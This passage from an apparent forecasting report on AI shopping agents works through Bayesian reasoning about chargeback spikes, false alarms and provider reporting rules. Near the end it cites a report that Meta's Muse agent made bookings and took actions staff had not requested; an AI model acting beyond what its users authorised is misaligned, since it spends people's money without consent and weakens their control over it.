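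The most useful new rule would require each large agent provider and wallet provider to file a short monthly report on orders, cancellations and disputes, with approved and unapproved purchases listed separately. Companies already have most of these numbers, but they have little reason to publish them if their competitors don't.

### Updating on a doubled chargeback rate

Suppose such a return shows that chargebacks on one agent's orders have doubled in a month. Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how much more likely a shared fault has become:

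P(fault | doubling) = P(doubling | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(doubling)

The starting probability of a fault is roughly 2% a month, based on the forecast's assumption that a large provider has a serious one about every four years. Such a fault makes at least 5% of orders go wrong without being noticed. If one in ten affected customers disputes the charge, a 5% error rate adds 0.5 percentage points to the chargeback rate, which would double a rate of 0.5%. Some faults would produce fewer disputes because shops accept returns, so we assume a 70% chance that the rate doubles if there is a fault.

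The rate could also double without a fault, for instance if thieves started using the agent with stolen cards. Assume the chance of this is 5% in any month. Out of 10,000 months, 200 would have a fault, and the rate would double in 140 of them. It would also double in 490 of the 9,800 months without a fault. The probability of a fault after a doubling is therefore 140 ÷ 630, or 22%.

That is eleven times the starting probability, but a harmless explanation is still more likely. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the chargeback rate doubled without a fault in only 1% of months, the probability would be 59%, but it would be 7% if that happened in 20% of months.

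Small samples produce many false alarms. A shop with 1,000 agent orders a month and a chargeback rate of 0.5% will average five chargebacks a month, but chance alone will produce ten or more in about 3% of months. Someone watching 20 such shops would see at least one false alarm in almost half of months. With 100,000 orders, chance would almost never double chargebacks from 500 to 1,000, although thieves or a fake shop still could.

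A forecaster also needs to separate the chance of a fault from the chance of a mass loss. In the middle scenario, a serious fault in 2027 has an 8% chance of affecting 100,000 people before the provider stops it. Multiplying that by the 22% chance of a serious fault gives a 1.8% chance of a mass loss, about the same as the scenario's risk from errors for all of 2027. The same signal in 2030 would imply about 10%, because agents would be placing far more orders.

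The next step would be to check the chargeback rates of other agents. If those had doubled too, the cause would more likely be a fake shop, bad product data or the season than an update to one agent. If only this agent's rate had risen and its cancellations had jumped a few weeks earlier, a shared fault would become more likely than not.

### Alarming news that says little

A report of one bad purchase should barely change the forecast. In November, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained that Muse had taken actions they had not requested. Ordinary errors may have caused more than a thousand unwanted purchases over the Black Friday weekend, and some of them were bound to be newsworthy. The report would matter more if dozens of people described the same booking error after the same update.

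Some statistics that seem to measure agents' mistakes count other things. PYMNTS's *57% of Large Firms Report Bot or Agent Incidents or Losses* (2026) groups agents with ordinary bots, and incidents with losses. Visa saw transactions started by malicious bots rise 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States. That may be a reason to expect more fake shops, but it doesn't show that shoppers' own agents are buying the wrong things.

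High risk scores can mislead in the same way. Lagonsin reports that Arkose Labs' systems rated 96.8% of sessions by the agent Instinct as medium or high risk because Instinct uses techniques common among attackers. Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. Muse's sessions grew more than 30-fold in September, and Arkose found no attacks among them either.
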